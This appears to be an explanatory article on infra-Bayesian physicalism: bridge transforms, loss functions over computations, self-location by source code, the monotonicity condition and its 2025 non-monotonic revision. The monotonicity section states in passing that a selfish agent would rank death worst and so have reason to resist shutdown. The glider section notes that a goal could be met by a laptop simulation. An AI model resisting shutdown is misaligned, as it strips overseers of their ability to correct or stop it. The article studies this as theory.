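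The test needs Knightian uncertainty about the programs. An agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no other output to compare, so the transform counts every universe as running 2 + 2. For a similar reason, nearly every program would count as running if the agent used single probability distributions.

Mixing hypotheses before applying the transform can also hide a computation. Suppose the display shows the program's output in one hypothesis and the opposite in another. The program runs in both. But in an equal mixture of the two, the display is random regardless of the program's output, so the program need not run. The agent therefore applies the transform to each hypothesis separately and then mixes the results.

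### Goals about computations

The loss function *L*(*y*, α) depends on what programs output and which of these facts the universe fixes. It does not depend on *x*, so a designer can write it without knowing which physics the agent will settle on.

The balance with two pans shows what this achieves. Let *R* be a program that takes a list of button presses and returns the contents of the pans, such as 10 if only the left one is full. The loss is 2 minus the number of diamonds that α guarantees. World A stores both bits of *R*'s output, world B stores the left bit and the tilt, and world C stores only the tilt. If the agent does not yet know what *R* returns, the results are:

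| Buttons pressed | α in A and B | Loss in A and B | α in C | Loss in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {00} | 2 | {00, 11} | 2 |
| Left | {10} | 1 | {10, 01} | 1 |
| Both | {11} | 0 | {00, 11} | 2 |

A and B store the pans differently, but in both worlds each memory state belongs to only one output of *R*. Both therefore run *R* and get the same loss, and nobody has to write a separate decoding rule for each.

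However, the hypotheses must already link *R*'s outputs to physical states. Kosoy wants a prior that includes all such links, so that the agent can learn from evidence which ones hold. But evidence can't distinguish A from C. If C has more than half of the prior probability, pressing one button has the lowest expected loss, so the agent stops at one diamond.

The table also changes once the agent works out what *R* returns. The theory treats any fact about a program that a hypothesis includes as fixed by the universe. An agent that had calculated *R* would therefore count two diamonds after pressing both buttons, even in C. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may be right, because the agent and its knowledge are part of the universe. That is a reasonable account of which computations run, but it would not satisfy an owner who wanted diamonds in the pans.

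The theory also gives a loss function for an agent that wants gliders. A region of a Game of Life history counts as real if the universe runs the programs that compute its cells from earlier ones. The agent takes the best real region and assumes the worst about everything outside it. Its hypotheses can represent the world as cells, coordinates or anything else, as the glider challenge requires. But the agent could also satisfy the goal by running the Game of Life on a laptop, because the definition does not distinguish a simulated grid from a physical one.

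For diamonds, the designer first chooses a theory of physics that defines them, such as classical chemistry or a simple form of quantum mechanics. A history that contains diamonds is real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel hold that no single theory is the right choice, and that two definitions may agree in our universe but differ in others. They leave open how to handle theories that involve chance.

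A theory that is only roughly right raises another problem, since a quantum universe doesn't exactly run a simulation of classical atoms. Kosoy and Appel propose leaving part of the simulated motion unspecified and treating it as Knightian uncertainty. One reader asked for evidence that this can turn rough models of physics into loss functions. The proposal makes sense as a way to represent missing laws, but it has not been worked out for an actual definition of diamond.

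### Finding oneself by source code

The agent uses the same criterion to locate itself, so a hypothesis needs no separate bridge rule. The agent knows its own source code *G*, a program that takes a history of actions and percepts and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, it considers *G* with a red room as input. If the universe would look different depending on whether *G* then returns "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand", the universe runs *G* on that input, and the agent can expect to see a red room.

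The number of times the universe runs *G* on the same input makes no difference to a physicalist agent. In Filan's interview, Kosoy argues that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms may look like two copies, but it is less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors counts as two. In Christiano's example, 999 simulated copies made an agent almost certain that it was in a simulation. A physicalist agent gives those copies no extra weight. A distant civilisation could still try to mislead it through hypotheses that favour a simulation, but Kosoy and Appel expect such hypotheses to lose the large advantage that simple bridge rules give them with a Cartesian agent.

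To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the beliefs in the bridge transform under which *G* acts as π prescribes:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in \mathrm{Br},\;\theta\text{ consistent with }\pi}\;\sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

Br is the mixture of the transformed hypotheses, with the physical universes left out. Suppose *G* can return 5 or 10, and the robot's loss is 10 minus the money it sees itself holding. Under the hypothesis that the robot will hold whichever note *G* returns, the loss is 5 if *G* returns 5 and 0 if *G* returns 10, so the robot takes the ten. Its beliefs don't fix *G*'s output, so it doesn't infer an action's consequences from a proof that it won't take that action, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does.

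The comparison is still only as good as the hypotheses, which might wrongly link the output 10 to a robot that drops the note.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor also runs *G*, so a policy determines both the prediction and the choice. Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian agents behave roughly as functional decision theory recommends in such cases. Physicalism adds a complication for selfish agents, whose losses depend only on their own experiences. If a predictor simulates such an agent, the simulation counts as one of the agent's experiences, and the agent may incur the losses that occur in the simulation. Kosoy and Appel expect that goals about things other than the agent's own experiences would avoid this problem, but they leave the question to later work.

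Kosoy and Appel also limit which outputs of *G* a policy controls. Suppose someone runs *G* with a false memory of having pressed a switch. If the agent had to treat this run as its own choice, it could not rely on its memory and so could not learn. A policy therefore controls only the outputs for real histories, in which the universe also ran *G* at every earlier step and *G* returned the remembered actions. They call this definition tentative. It makes learning possible by excluding cases of corrupted memory, though these can happen to an embedded agent.

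### The monotonicity condition

The original bridge transform can establish that a universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. A more detailed description of the universe might reveal a small feature that depends on the program. So whenever the transform allows a case in which a program is not running, it also allows one in which the program is running.

Oddly, this gives an agent that plans for the worst case no reason to prevent a computation it counts as bad. Suppose a program simulates a person in pain, and the designer sets the loss at 5 if it runs and 0 if it does not. Even if the agent switches off every computer, the transform allows the case in which the program runs, so the worst-case loss is still 5. Now suppose the program simulates a happy person, and the loss is 0 if it runs and 5 if it does not. Making sure it runs lowers the worst-case loss from 5 to 0, so the agent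 will run it.

Kosoy and Appel prove that every loss function is equivalent to one that never rises when the universe runs more computations. To construct it, they replace the loss of each case with the highest loss among that case and all those in which the universe also fixes further facts about programs. This changes the first example's losses of 5 and 0 to 5 and 5. The requirement that loss functions have this form is the monotonicity condition. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and a green room, it means that

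$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red only})\ge L(\text{both})\quad\text{and}\quad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green only})\ge L(\text{both})$$

The agent may prefer one room to the other, but it can never prefer seeing neither room to seeing one of them. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to them. Creating another, disconnected world can never make things worse by the agent's values, even if that world contains only suffering.

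People's preferences seem to violate this condition, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people are not perfect physicalists, so their preferences may require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. This explanation could keep the theory viable as an account of ideal agents, but it would make it harder to give such an agent human goals.

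They also suggest that an agent can never be certain that death ends its experience. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst outcomes. This poorly describes people who would prefer death to extreme suffering precisely because they expect to feel nothing. The other options were that the formalism is wrong or that its consequences are correct, however strange they seem.

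Kosoy and Appel think monotonicity might do little damage in practice. An AI that used a monotonic version of its user's goals would make the wrong choice between a terrible future and no future, but something else would probably have gone badly wrong before it faced that choice. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to. Kosoy and Appel admit they may have overlooked other failures. About a year later, Kosoy still regarded monotonicity as the strongest objection to the theory.

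### The 2025 revision

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025 with mathematics by Kosoy, removes the condition. It replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from the cases where the universe fixes as few facts about programs as the hypothesis permits. Unlike the original, the new transform does not add cases with more computations than the hypothesis calls for. In the example of the person in pain, switching off the computers now reduces the loss from 5 to 0.

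A universe counts as not running a program only if nothing in it depends on the program's output. In a universe that doesn't compute 7 × 9, for example, nobody has ever worked out the answer or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. A hypothesis also can't assert that the answer is 63 unless the universe computes it. An agent can still have partial knowledge of a program's output. It might conclude from general principles that a simulated person would be unhappy, without running the simulation that would show exactly how.

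Under the original transform, narrowing a hypothesis never adds possibilities, but the revision gives up this useful property. Suppose there is only one possible physical universe, and a program returns either 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is not running, because the universe is the same in both cases. If the agent's hypothesis then narrows to the output 1, the conservative transform implies that the program is running, which the agent had ruled out. An agent that wants to avoid running a harmful program may therefore be confident that the program isn't running only because it knows too little.

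In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair but rejected it because they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren proves that the new transform has several other desirable properties, but not that agents using it can learn. Ogren calls this missing learning theory the biggest remaining hole in physicalism.

### Proofs and open problems

The results so far mostly concern the bridge transform. Kosoy and Appel proved that it exists for every finite hypothesis and that ignoring α gives back the original belief about programs and physics. They also translated ordinary Cartesian hypotheses into their framework. If nothing in the world simulates the agent on histories that do not occur, a selfish physicalist agent gives every policy the same loss as a Cartesian agent would. This also holds if the agent can use a computer, provided the programs it runs are not connected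 with its own choices.

These results cover finite sets of programs and physical universes. With infinitely many universes, the transform can be discontinuous. For example, suppose the two possible outputs of a program lead to displays that become more and more alike. The universe runs the program as long as any reliable difference between the displays remains, but need not run it once they are identical.

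Kosoy's wider programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to build a mathematical theory of agents that can support proofs of safety. The programme relies on upper bounds on an agent's regret, but nobody has proved one for physicalist agents. Kosoy and Appel also did not specify a simplicity prior for their hypotheses, although Kosoy thinks one like Solomonoff's would not be hard to construct.

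AIXI also has no obvious physicalist version, because the theory evaluates an agent through its source code and AIXI, being uncomputable, has none. Kosoy and Appel instead measure an agent's intelligence on a logarithmic scale, by how rarely a random policy does at least as well. In base 2, if one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 10. Kosoy and Appel expect that programs can reach any finite score but have not proved it.

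In another of the agenda's approaches to goals about unseen facts, the designer writes the goal for the states of one model, and each hypothesis must include a translation from its own states into that model. Kosoy and Appel object that such a translation is itself a bridge rule. It could allow a short hypothesis in which, for example, a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red. Physicalism avoids this by giving all hypotheses the same domain for goals. Kosoy told a reader that the theory deals with ontology identification "by asserting" that facts about computations are the correct ontology.

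The designer still has to express "diamond" as a computation, but only once, instead of once for every model the agent might adopt. The loss function also does not refer to particular actions or sensors, so an agent could pass it on unchanged to a successor with a different body and a different theory of physics. The successor could still act differently if it had different beliefs about the world.

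Ogren argues that physicalism solves the problems of unobserved rewards and embedded agency without extra machinery, and sees this as a sign that the theory captures something fundamental. The theory lets an agent represent its own computer and facts it will never observe, but this doesn't ensure that the agent's beliefs about them will be accurate. Ogren notes that formal guarantees would require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.
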